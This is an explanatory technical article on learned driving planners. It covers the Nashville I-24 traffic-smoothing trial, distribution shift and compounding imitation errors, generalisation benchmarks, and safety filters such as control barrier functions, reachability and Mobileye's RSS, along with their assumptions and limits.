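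From 14 to 18 November 2022, the team sent 100 cars into morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that more than 150 trained drivers took part, following two fixed routes in cars operating at Level 2 automation. The fleet drove 22,752 miles in total.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) describes a two-layer system. A central server estimated traffic speed along the road and sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. It used data sent by the cars every second and data from a commercial service with a delay of about three minutes. Software in each car then combined the target with the car's own sensor measurements. It requested accelerations on the Toyota RAV4s and changed the settings of the built-in adaptive cruise control on the Nissan Rogues and Cadillac XT5s. Some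 controllers used RL, while others used MPC or explicit formulas.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the learned controllers were trained. In a simulated single lane, the leading vehicle repeated speeds recorded on I-24. A car with the learned policy followed it, and behind that car were 24 simulated human drivers controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, with random noise added so that waves would form. The aim was to save fuel for all the traffic, not just the equipped car. The reality gap here includes human behaviour, since real drivers may respond to a steady car differently from the simulated ones.

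Roadside cameras recorded the surrounding traffic as well as the test cars. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) reports 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of road. On 16 November alone, they captured 143,010 miles of driving, according to a team statement in AutoVision News' *AI-Equipped Vehicles Could Help Smooth Traffic Congestion According to Recent Study*. The team estimated fuel use by applying vehicle energy models to the recorded motion.

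The cameras did record an effect on traffic, most clearly with a controller that involved no learning. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) that a single car using an explicit feedback rule in one of the four lanes reduced speed oscillations and the speed differences between vehicles. Jang and colleagues also discuss flow-smoothing benefits from the learned controllers in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where an RL controller developed from I-24 recordings achieved notable fuel savings in simulation, even with few equipped cars.

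The whole fleet's effect on traffic is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same rush hour without the test cars. Comparing one morning with another can't isolate the effect of a learned policy, because traffic varies from day to day and the team designed the system to allow overnight changes of controller.

The trial showed that policies trained in simulation could control the speed of ordinary production cars in dense traffic, with trained drivers supervising. It offers little evidence about crash risk, because the fleet drove less than 5% of the average distance American drivers travel per police-reported crash.

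The 2026 emissions study used I-24 camera recordings to generate more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories and estimate how much pollution smoother traffic could avoid. The estimate covers the potential of wave smoothing in general, not the savings the 100 cars achieved.

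## What happens when driving conditions differ from the training data?

The drivers in the Nashville trial could take over if a learned controller encountered something missing from its simulator. A driverless car has no such backup, and no training set covers everything it will encounter. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it encounters in use. It can arise on a familiar road, when the policy's own small errors carry the car into positions absent from the data. It can also result from external changes, such as a new city, snow, an unfamiliar sign or drivers who behave differently.

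### How small errors build up

Suppose a policy copies an expert driver and makes a mistake with probability ε per step, measured on the states the expert visited. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much these mistakes can add to the total penalty over T steps, where the penalty for each step is between 0 and 1, for instance 1 when the car is off the road and 0 otherwise.

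Until its first mistake, the policy is exactly where the expert would be. The chance of making any mistake in T steps is therefore at most ε added up T times, or εT. After that mistake the car may be somewhere the expert never went, and the training data give no reason to expect good driving there. In the worst case the policy pays the full cost for the whole drive, which is at most T. The expected extra cost is then at most

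εT × T = εT²

Suppose a policy errs once in a thousand steps on the expert's route (ε = 0.001) and drives for 100 steps (T = 100), which takes ten seconds at ten decisions a second. The bound is then 10, so up to 10 of the 100 steps could go wrong on average. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound to 40.

The bound on the extra cost can be much lower if the policy has a low error rate on the states it visits itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares the policy with the expert by handing control from the expert to the policy one step at a time. Each handover adds a mistake with probability ε, and a mistake adds at most u to the cost if the expert drives from then on, so the extra cost over T steps is at most uεT. With u = 1 and the same ε and T, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10.

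The training method *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation) aims to improve a driving policy with examples from its own driving. An expert drives first, and the policy learns from the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each state the policy reaches with the correct action. The developers add these examples to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat.

A real policy may do worse than the figure of 0.1, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve on the states the policy itself reaches, and DAgger's full guarantee includes an additional constant term. The bound also depends on u, which is small when an expert can easily correct an error, such as being 20 cm off the lane centre, and large when the expert can't, as after a collision with the parked van. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T and DAgger's advantage disappears.

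Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing video game, on a track with no barriers. Extra laps by the human expert did not help a policy that only copied them, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. DAgger is much harder to use on public roads, because it requires letting an imperfect policy drive, and an expert can't label states that are missing from a fixed set of recordings.

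Theorists still disagree about how badly plain copying performs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that total error can be kept from growing faster than in proportion to T without extra help from the expert. The proof requires a training loss based on the probability the policy gives to the expert's action, a deterministic expert, and a network capable of reproducing that expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that no policy can match continuous actions, such as steering angles, as closely as that proof requires. It constructs problems in which the errors of a smooth, deterministic copy grow exponentially with T, even though the system itself damps out disturbances.

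These are worst cases and may not resemble a car driving in a lane. In an experiment by Foster and colleagues with a simulated walking robot, whose actions are continuous, longer tasks did not make copying worse. Simchowitz and colleagues report that diffusion policies and policies that commit to several actions at once did better on their hard example, and that plain copying works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path.

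### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Giving more information to a policy that imitates a human driver can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian ahead. In this failure, called *causal confusion*, the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it.

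The car's recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way, because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. Suppose a recording has 30 seconds of waiting at a red light followed by 10 seconds of driving, at ten steps a second. A policy that repeats the previous action is right at 399 of the 400 steps. It is wrong only when the light turns green, so when it controls the car, the car never sets off. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In six simulated robot tasks, they found that the next actions of policies trained to imitate an expert were easier to predict from their previous actions than the expert's were.

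De Haan and colleagues reproduce a comparison by other researchers that shows the effect in a realistic driving game. Giving a policy the car's past positions improved its predictions on recorded driving, so an open-loop test would have favoured it over a policy without that history. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance of the other policy and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

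One remedy, from Wen and colleagues, is to train the network to discard information about the previous action unless it helps to predict the next one. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an earlier fix for cars that stop and never restart, in which the network also has to predict the car's speed. De Haan and colleagues train a policy on many subsets of the inputs, then find the right subset by asking an expert or running the policy. They need this second step because recordings alone generally can't show which inputs are causes.

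### New cities and disturbed steering

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners against changes in the world and errors in the car's own motion. All tests were closed-loop simulations in which the planner received object positions directly.

The first track uses drone recordings of traffic converted into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 180 in San Francisco and 101 in Berlin. Many contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's own scenes. The learned planners had been trained only on nuPlan's North American and Singaporean data.

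The second track adds random errors to the commanded acceleration and steering rate. *Jitter* draws a new error at every step. *Drift* changes gradually, so an error persists for about half a second, as it might in a crosswind. These are the scores out of 100 when other traffic replays its recorded paths, with both disturbances at their highest setting:

| Planner | Type | Val14 | New cities | Val14 with jitter | Val14 with drift |
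|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| CaRL | RL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 88.4 | 87.1 |

The best four planners score within four points of one another on Val14, but CaRL leads by more than 24 points in the new cities. PLUTO has the lowest score for a single city, 11.9 in Sindelfingen.

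Drift harmed every planner more than jitter did, although its typical error was only about half as large. A planner can correct an isolated error at the next step, but persistent errors push the car steadily off course. In one example, the Diffusion Planner wandered from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. Ross and Bagnell described this build-up of errors. CaRL learned by trial and error, so its training included many recoveries.

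CaRL leads in the new cities mostly because it makes more progress. It covered 83% of the human driver's distance, compared with 50% for PDM-Closed, and both avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of scenarios. When the other vehicles could react, PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions in 90% of scenarios and CaRL in 84%. With this reactive traffic, PLUTO's overall score rose to 63.0, not far behind CaRL's 70.3.

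With strong drift in the new cities, CaRL scored 68.6 and the other planners scored between 23.1 and 40.9. Canevaro and colleagues describe drift and unfamiliar cities as compounding each other. But every planner lost fewer points to drift in the new cities than on Val14, perhaps because many scenarios there had already scored zero without drift.

The drop between Val14 and the new cities reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty, since a crowded street is hard even for a planner that has trained on it. The researchers also relaxed several limits for these scenarios because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original limits, compared with about 90 under the relaxed ones. For example, a car could stray up to 3 m outside the drivable area, instead of 0.3 m, before it counted as a violation. CaRL's reward closely resembles the benchmark's score, which may explain part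 of its advantage. The test included only one RL planner, so the results can't show that RL in general copes better with new places.

### Rare situations in familiar cities

interPlan, the benchmark on which PDM-Closed scored about 41, keeps nuPlan's roads and changes what happens on them. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built its 80 scenarios by adding obstacles, pedestrians, traffic or new destinations to recorded scenes. There are ten of each type. They also tried a hybrid in which a language model, Llama-7B, reads a description of the scene once a second and chooses a manoeuvre, such as merging left or overtaking. PDM-Closed then works out the motion.

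| Situation | PDM-Closed | With Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 27 |
| Accident site | 0 | 20 |
| Pedestrians stepping into the road | 48 | 48 |
| Edging round a parked vehicle | 74 | 93 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle in the oncoming lane | 9 | 28 |
| Lane changes, light traffic | 62 | 81 |
| Lane changes, medium traffic | 62 | 48 |
| Lane changes, heavy traffic | 62 | 80 |

The parked van from the first example would fall into one of two rows, depending on how far it sticks out. PDM-Closed can often edge past without leaving its lane, but it overtook through the oncoming lane in only one of ten scenarios, the one with no oncoming traffic. Its score of 62 for lane changes is misleading because it earned those points for driving smoothly and safely without ever reaching the target lane.

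The language model raised the average score from 42 to 53. In the lane-change scenarios, the car reached the target lane 43% of the time, but its collision-avoidance score fell from 100 to 87. The car also switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck. A larger version of Llama scored lower, at 48. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones could do. Each type also had only ten scenarios, so one success or failure could move a score by up to ten points.

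### Bad weather and aggressive traffic

interPlan and *Shift & Drift* bypass the cameras, but weather affects them first. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that severe image noise cut the score of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, from 88.0 to 78.1. The paper's remedy adjusts the network while it is in use. In simulated fog, this recovered 57.6% of the lost path accuracy on average across six models, but only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. In snow, the figures were 26.0% and 19.9%.

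In bad weather, a different sensor may help more than a better network. *Radar2Plan* (2026) compared planners using cameras with planners using radar, which fog and snow obstruct less. Radar alone gave more accurate plans in 19 of 20 bad-weather comparisons, and in heavy snow it reduced the error by 6 to 16 m. These were open-loop tests, so they don't show whether the car would have crashed.

Small differences between planners in such tests are not very reliable. *GraphWorld* (2026) and *DIVER* (2025) each compare their own planner with one called SparseDrive, using recordings with artificial snow, rain and fog. In snow, *GraphWorld* reports a collision rate of 0.17% for its own planner and 0.30% for SparseDrive, but *DIVER* reports 0.17% for SparseDrive.

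Changes in other drivers' behaviour can have a much larger effect. *FocalAD* (2025) compares planners' results on ordinary recordings and on a version where the surrounding traffic turns aggressive. The collision rate of UniAD, the end-to-end system that a textbook planner outperformed, rose from 0.63% to 3.95%. The rate for another planner, VAD, rose from 0.26% to 7.05%.

### Collecting or inventing the missing data

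More training data helps if it includes the situations that were missing. A situation that occurs once in a million kilometres will appear about ten times in 10 million kilometres of recordings, and almost all the rest will be ordinary driving. The variety of the data therefore matters more than its volume, as the self-play experiments with 10,000 maps suggested.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites research in which path errors and collisions rose substantially when planners moved to a new city without further training. It also cites work by Wayve showing that large models can transfer directly to cities similar to those in their training data, but need new recordings where traffic is distinctly different. The paper's own method adapts a policy using only a map of the new city, which can show that traffic drives on the left but not how readily local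 drivers give way.

Developers can also generate rare scenes with a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) turned a model of ordinary traffic into an opponent that selects one or two vehicles in each scene and learns to make them obstruct the planner. The software works out how much each vehicle contributed by rerunning the scene with that vehicle behaving normally. The researchers then froze the opponent and trained the planner against it, with a penalty if ordinary driving got worse.

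The gains were modest. The planner's score rose from 41.0 to 45.9 on InterPlan10, which appears to be the original 80 interPlan scenarios, and from 34.9 to 40.7 on a set of rare scenes that the researchers compiled themselves. On a random sample of nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, the planner scored 90.7 with the penalty and 88.6 without it. On the full interPlan set, PDM-Closed still scored higher than the planner, at 69.6 to 58.7.

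Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by the quality of its world model and does not cover every scenario. Their model generates only the movements of road users, so it can produce a dangerous cut-in but not a flooded road or the stop arm of a school bus.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

If training can't cover every driving condition, the car could at least detect unfamiliar ones. One method trains several networks on the same data and measures how much their outputs disagree. De Haan and colleagues use disagreement between policies to choose which states to show an expert. Another method measures how far the network's internal description of a scene is from its descriptions of the training scenes.

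Networks trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut, so disagreement between them is not a reliable warning of unfamiliar conditions. Ten policies that have learned to repeat their previous action would all agree to stay stopped when a light turns green. Measuring distance from the training data can instead cause false alarms, since a strangely painted lorry may look very unusual but require no special driving.

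False alarms are also hard to avoid when unfamiliar scenes are rare. A detector might catch 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flag 1% of familiar ones. If one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 scenes, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

*Conformal prediction* gives a calibrated margin instead of a yes-or-no alarm. Engineers measure a predictor's errors on examples it was not trained on. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m for a pedestrian's predicted position, the planner treats everywhere within 0.8 m of that position as possibly occupied.

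The guarantee holds if the new case is *exchangeable* with the 99 calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This is true even if the predictor is bad, though the margin will then be wide.

The 90% guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, when it is most needed, because it assumes that errors are exchangeable. Errors measured in dry Phoenix, for example, are not exchangeable with errors in snowy Munich. A new planner can also break this assumption, because pedestrians react to what the car does and may move in ways that are missing from the calibration data.

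Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all cases. If 2% of scenes are rare and the margin fails in every one of them, the method can still meet the target by succeeding in 92% of the other scenes. Stricter targets need more data, and a 99.999% guarantee requires at least 99,999 calibration examples. Some versions widen the margin after recent failures, but that adjustment comes too late if the failure has already caused a crash.

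### Why stopping is not always safe

An alarm for unfamiliar conditions is useful only if the car can then do something safe, and the obvious choice is to stop. Stopping usually works at walking pace on an empty campus, but it can cause a collision on a motorway. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm and stops in about 56 m. A driver following two seconds (60 m) behind at the same speed has about 116 m in which to stop. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the second car needs 120 m and hits the first at about 24 km/h.

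Where the car stops also matters, because stopping on a level crossing, in a tunnel or across the path of a fire engine creates a new hazard. The safety proof for MPC counted a stopped car as safe only by assuming that nothing would drive into it. Pulling over is often better, but the car must then find a free space and cross other lanes using the same perception and planning that the alarm has flagged as possibly unreliable.

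A vehicle that stops too readily is useless and can be dangerous. Shen and colleagues list the "freezing robot" problem among the failures of planners in crowds, where excessive caution leaves the robot unable to move. With the detector from the earlier example, a car that assessed a new scene every ten seconds would stop for a false alarm about once every 17 minutes. Raising the threshold would reduce these stops, but the car would then keep driving in more situations that differ from its training data.

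## Can a safety filter make a learned planner safe?

A *safety filter* is a separate component that checks each action the planner proposes and changes it if it could lead to an unsafe state. It does this however the planner chose the action, and it does not have to recognise unfamiliar scenes. Engineers can then leave most of the driving to a neural network that nobody can fully analyse, and prove safety for the simpler filter. The proof still depends on assumptions about the road, the sensors and other people. Filters have kept real cars within their limits on test tracks, but in simulation they often failed when the assumed tyre grip was wrong.

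### Propose, check, fall back

In each cycle, the learned planner proposes a trajectory or a command, and the filter predicts the motion that would result. If that motion is safe, the filter passes the proposal on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest safe command or a fallback, such as braking in the lane. The two-second collision check in the hybrid planner Mosaic is a basic version of this design.

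*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) explains how such a system can always keep a safe manoeuvre available. Suppose the car can already brake safely when the planner proposes pulling out round the parked van. The filter accepts the proposal only if another safe manoeuvre will be available one step later, whatever other road users do. Otherwise, the car carries out the braking manoeuvre it already has. The argument resembles recursive feasibility in MPC. It requires the car to start in a safe state and the prediction to include everything other road users could do.

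### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h measures how far the car is from danger. It is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, give the standard condition, which in slightly different notation is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. The filter looks for the command u that is closest to the planner's command and satisfies this condition.

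For a car approaching the parked van, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the gap, v the speed and a the braking the engineers assume the car can achieve. The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the gap that would remain after a full stop. If the car brakes at a rate u, the gap shrinks at v metres per second while the stopping distance shrinks at vu/a. The condition then becomes

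u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

At 15 m/s with a = 8 m/s², the car needs about 14 m to stop, so a gap of 20 m counts as safe, with h at about 6 m. If α is 1 per second, the filter requires immediate braking of at least 4.8 m/s². If α is 2, it requires 1.7 m/s², and if α is 3, it requires none yet. Raising α lets the planner drive without intervention for longer but makes the braking harder at the end.

Suppose the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². It now needs 37.5 m to stop, so if it brakes as hard as it can from 20 m away, it still hits the van at about 37 km/h. The proof is correct, but it depends on the car being able to brake at 8 m/s², which is impossible on this road. With the correct value of a, h would have been −17.5 m, and the filter would have had to intervene much earlier.

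Stopping in a straight line is an easy case, because a simple formula gives the stopping distance. Dallas and colleagues note that valid barrier functions are hard to design for complex systems, and that standard ones use only the present state, without accounting for what lies ahead. A car may enter a bend too fast before a filter based on a standard barrier function reacts, and the correction may then be abrupt or too late.

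### Looking further ahead

A *predictive safety filter* uses MPC to look ahead and check the learned command. The optimiser searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to that command, respects every limit and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as a standstill. If it finds none, the car follows the rest of the last valid plan. The filter must solve a demanding optimisation problem in every cycle.

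*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* does most of this work in advance. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, define a margin ℓ as the distance from the car's centre of gravity to the nearest edge of its corridor. For each starting state x, they then calculate

V(x) = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the smallest ℓ along the path

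If V(x) is positive, the car can stay inside the corridor for the whole horizon, even against the worst disturbance in the assumed range. If V(x) is negative, some disturbance in that range can push the car out whatever the car does.

An exact calculation covers a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. The vehicle model used by Sahin and colleagues has eight variables, so 50 values for each would produce about 39 trillion points. Researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate V. This can work well. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), a controller for a miniature race car crashed in all 30 runs, after an average of 36 m. With a learned filter, it did not crash in any run and averaged 187 m.

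But an approximation of V does not prove that the filter is safe. In simulations by Dallas and colleagues, briefly trained filters had failure rates of 30% to 66%, and the rate was still 8% after longer training. Sahin and colleagues describe their learned function as uncertified and rely on tests to show that it works.

Engineers can also calculate reachable sets for other road users. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 9 m after three seconds, and a car that stayed out of that circle could hardly drive past a pavement with people on it. Designers shrink the set by assuming people follow certain rules. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks a language model's decisions in this way, guarantees collision-free driving only when other road users obey the traffic rules and fit the motion models it assumes.

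### Mobileye's responsibility-sensitive safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such rules in 2017 under the name *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS). Its best-known formula gives the minimum gap behind another car:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a before it responds, then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

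If both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is about 26 m. If the engineers assume the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², the gap falls to about 10 m. The formula doesn't determine which value of b is right. A low value makes the car leave gaps that other drivers will fill.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and rules for right of way and for places where the view is blocked. When a gap becomes dangerously small, the car must make a defined response, usually braking. If everyone followed the rules and the assumed values were correct, there would be no collisions. A car that follows the rules can still be hit by someone who doesn't, but under RSS the other person would be to blame. The guarantee therefore concerns responsibility for a crash, which matters for liability but is less useful to passengers.

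### What the proofs take for granted

A safety filter can't brake for a pedestrian who is missing from its input. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested three versions of a filter on learned cruise-control policies in simulation. Each version made between 1,132 and 1,286 unsafe episodes safe, and none made a safe episode unsafe. However, the simulator gave the filter exact speeds and gaps, so the tests don't show how it would perform with sensor error.

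On a real car, the planner and the filter may also make the same perception error. In *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues use MPC to correct a network's path, but the MPC takes its obstacle map from that same network. If the network fails to detect a cyclist, neither the plan nor the correction accounts for the cyclist. A filter with its own sensors and detection software offers more protection.

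The vehicle model must also be close enough to reality. Sahin and colleagues measured how close by giving their filter the wrong friction coefficient in simulation. Without a filter, their deliberately poor controller left the corridor in every run. These are the failure rates with it, over 30 runs per setting:

| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
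| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

The filter tolerated errors of about 0.1 in the assumed grip, but errors of 0.3 around the true value of 0.92 made it fail in roughly 90% of runs. As expected, overestimating grip was much worse on the more slippery surface. More surprisingly, underestimating grip also caused failures, because the filter intervened as if grip were low and the resulting commands could take the car out of the corridor. Assuming low grip is therefore not automatically safe when the car has to steer as well as stop.

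A safety filter depends on other road users staying within the predicted range. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats predicting human drivers' intentions arbitrarily far ahead as impossible in practice, and relies on a fallback such as controlled braking beyond the point where prediction is practical. That fallback must then work. When no plan passes the check in *AutoAgent0* (2026), the vehicle brakes, but this braking doesn't have to pass the check and has no comparable assurance. It may even cause a crash, as in the example of the false alarm on a motorway.

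### The cost of needless braking

A filter that guards against the worst case will often intervene when no collision would have happened. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tested this at a simulated intersection, with 100 cases each for three, four and five vehicles. The learned controller alone caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 cases. The filter prevented all of them, but it also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

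Margins also slow the car down. Sahin and colleagues tested a version of their filter that allows for a 10% error in friction in either direction. On unfamiliar simulated tracks, it reduced average speed by about 3% at a friction coefficient of 0.92 and by 8% at 0.6. A smaller margin would require estimating grip more accurately, which is as hard for a filter as for MPC.

### Tests on real vehicles

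Dallas and colleagues tested their filter on a full-size car with a human driver trying to race round an oval with 12 m bends. The car stayed within the road edges throughout. It slowed from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s as it entered the bends, and the filter changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (34°) at the wheels. Each correction took about 3 milliseconds to calculate. In one bend the driver steered too little, and when the same commands were simulated without the filter, the car ended up outside the track.

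Sahin and colleagues ran a harder test, in which a professional driver tried to leave the corridor. The full-size electric car reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 0.99 g, close to the limit of its tyres, but did not leave the corridor in any session. The filter changed 84% of the driver's commands, and near the edge it often steered in the opposite direction. It also kept the car inside the corridor during ten-lap runs by an automatic racing controller.

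The corridor was 6.8 m wide, and only the car's centre of gravity had to stay inside it, so a wheel over the line didn't count as a failure. All sessions took place on dry pavement, but the researchers also gave the filter wrong friction values, from 0.80 to 1.00 when they had measured 0.92, and it still worked. In simulation, it first failed at 0.72 and 1.12, which they didn't try on the car.

*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates reachable sets while the vehicle is driving. This reduced safety violations by more than 99% in a racing simulation, and a physical model car drove without crashing.

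Another approach uses reachability during training instead of on the road. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained with a penalty for entering states from which a crash or skid might be unavoidable. The researchers estimated these states from more than 300 emergency manoeuvres by professional drivers. In simulation, the policy avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane in all ten runs, compared with seven of ten for a version that penalised only immediate danger. The researchers then tested the policy in a production car at about 15 m/s on a surface with a friction coefficient of about 0.3, with electronic stability control off. It kept more clearance and slid less afterwards than an MPC baseline. The training penalty discourages unsafe actions, but nothing in the design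 blocks them on the road.

None of these tests put a filter behind a learned planner on a full-size car. In the two filter tests, a human or a conventional controller supplied the commands. Those tests are good evidence that a filter can handle a car near its physical limits when the friction and the track are known, but neither tested perception or included other road users.

### Production cars with two systems

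The Nvidia software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety system. Kani says in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that this provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. According to Nvidia, the conventional system has its own safety-certified perception and planning. This could help when the network misses an object that the conventional system detects.

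The design needs a way to choose between the two systems. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. Stellar Moments' *Jensen Huang CES 2026 Keynote*, an unofficial summary of a talk by Nvidia's chief executive, says this evaluator gives control to the network when confidence is high and to the conventional system when it is low. If that is accurate, the design depends on recognising unfamiliar situations, a problem that a simple filter avoids.

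Kani cites Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, which named the CLA its best performer of 2025. Euro NCAP rates crash protection and driver assistance, so the award doesn't show how well the evaluator chooses. Nvidia's account gives no figures for how often the conventional system takes over. The CLA's system also requires a human supervisor. In October 2026, Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia extended their partnership to work towards Level 4 limousines (Zurvas, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, 2026). Later that month, Potter found in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of Nvidia's European self-driving projects was yet a full commercial service on public roads.

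Waymo's driverless cars use something closer to a filter, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes as an independent layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is itself AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it isn't the small, provable component of the textbook design. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice-president said that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Axios points out that this argument also benefits Waymo commercially. Waymo has published no figures on how often the layer rejects a trajectory or wrongly blocks a good one.

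### Proving things about the network itself

*Formal verification* of a neural network would reduce reliance on a filter. It proves that the network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a defined set, whereas a test checks only one input.

The usual technique is *bound propagation*. For example, a neuron might output max(0, 2p − q), where p and q are the brightness of two pixels. If p is between 0.4 and 0.6 and q is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier computes such ranges layer by layer until it has one for the steering command. If that range is within the safe limits, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the set.

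The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones because simple bounds ignore how neurons depend on one another. A wide range may cross the safe limit even though the network's output never does. The verifier can then split the input set into smaller pieces and try again, which takes time.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this to four networks that steer a simulated car at a constant 20 mph. The car had 0.67 m to spare on each side of its lane. From the equations of the bicycle model, the researchers calculated that it could tolerate a lasting steering error of about 0.8°. They then took pairs of images from the same positions, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and defined every blend between them:

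image(s) = clear + s × (disturbed − clear), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier had to handle only one unknown, s, instead of thousands of pixels. It covered every value of s at 133 positions along a road in minutes on one graphics processor. It found conditions in which a network trained only on clear images failed, and preliminary evidence of failures at intermediate strengths that tests at only the lowest and highest strengths would miss.

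The proof covers these blends, which may differ from real fog of medium density. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a mathematical model of fog. Its images looked similar to the simulator's, but the network reacted to them far more strongly. They also left out rain, because its random changes can't be represented as a blend of two fixed images. They consider describing the disturbance a bigger obstacle to verification than solving the mathematics.

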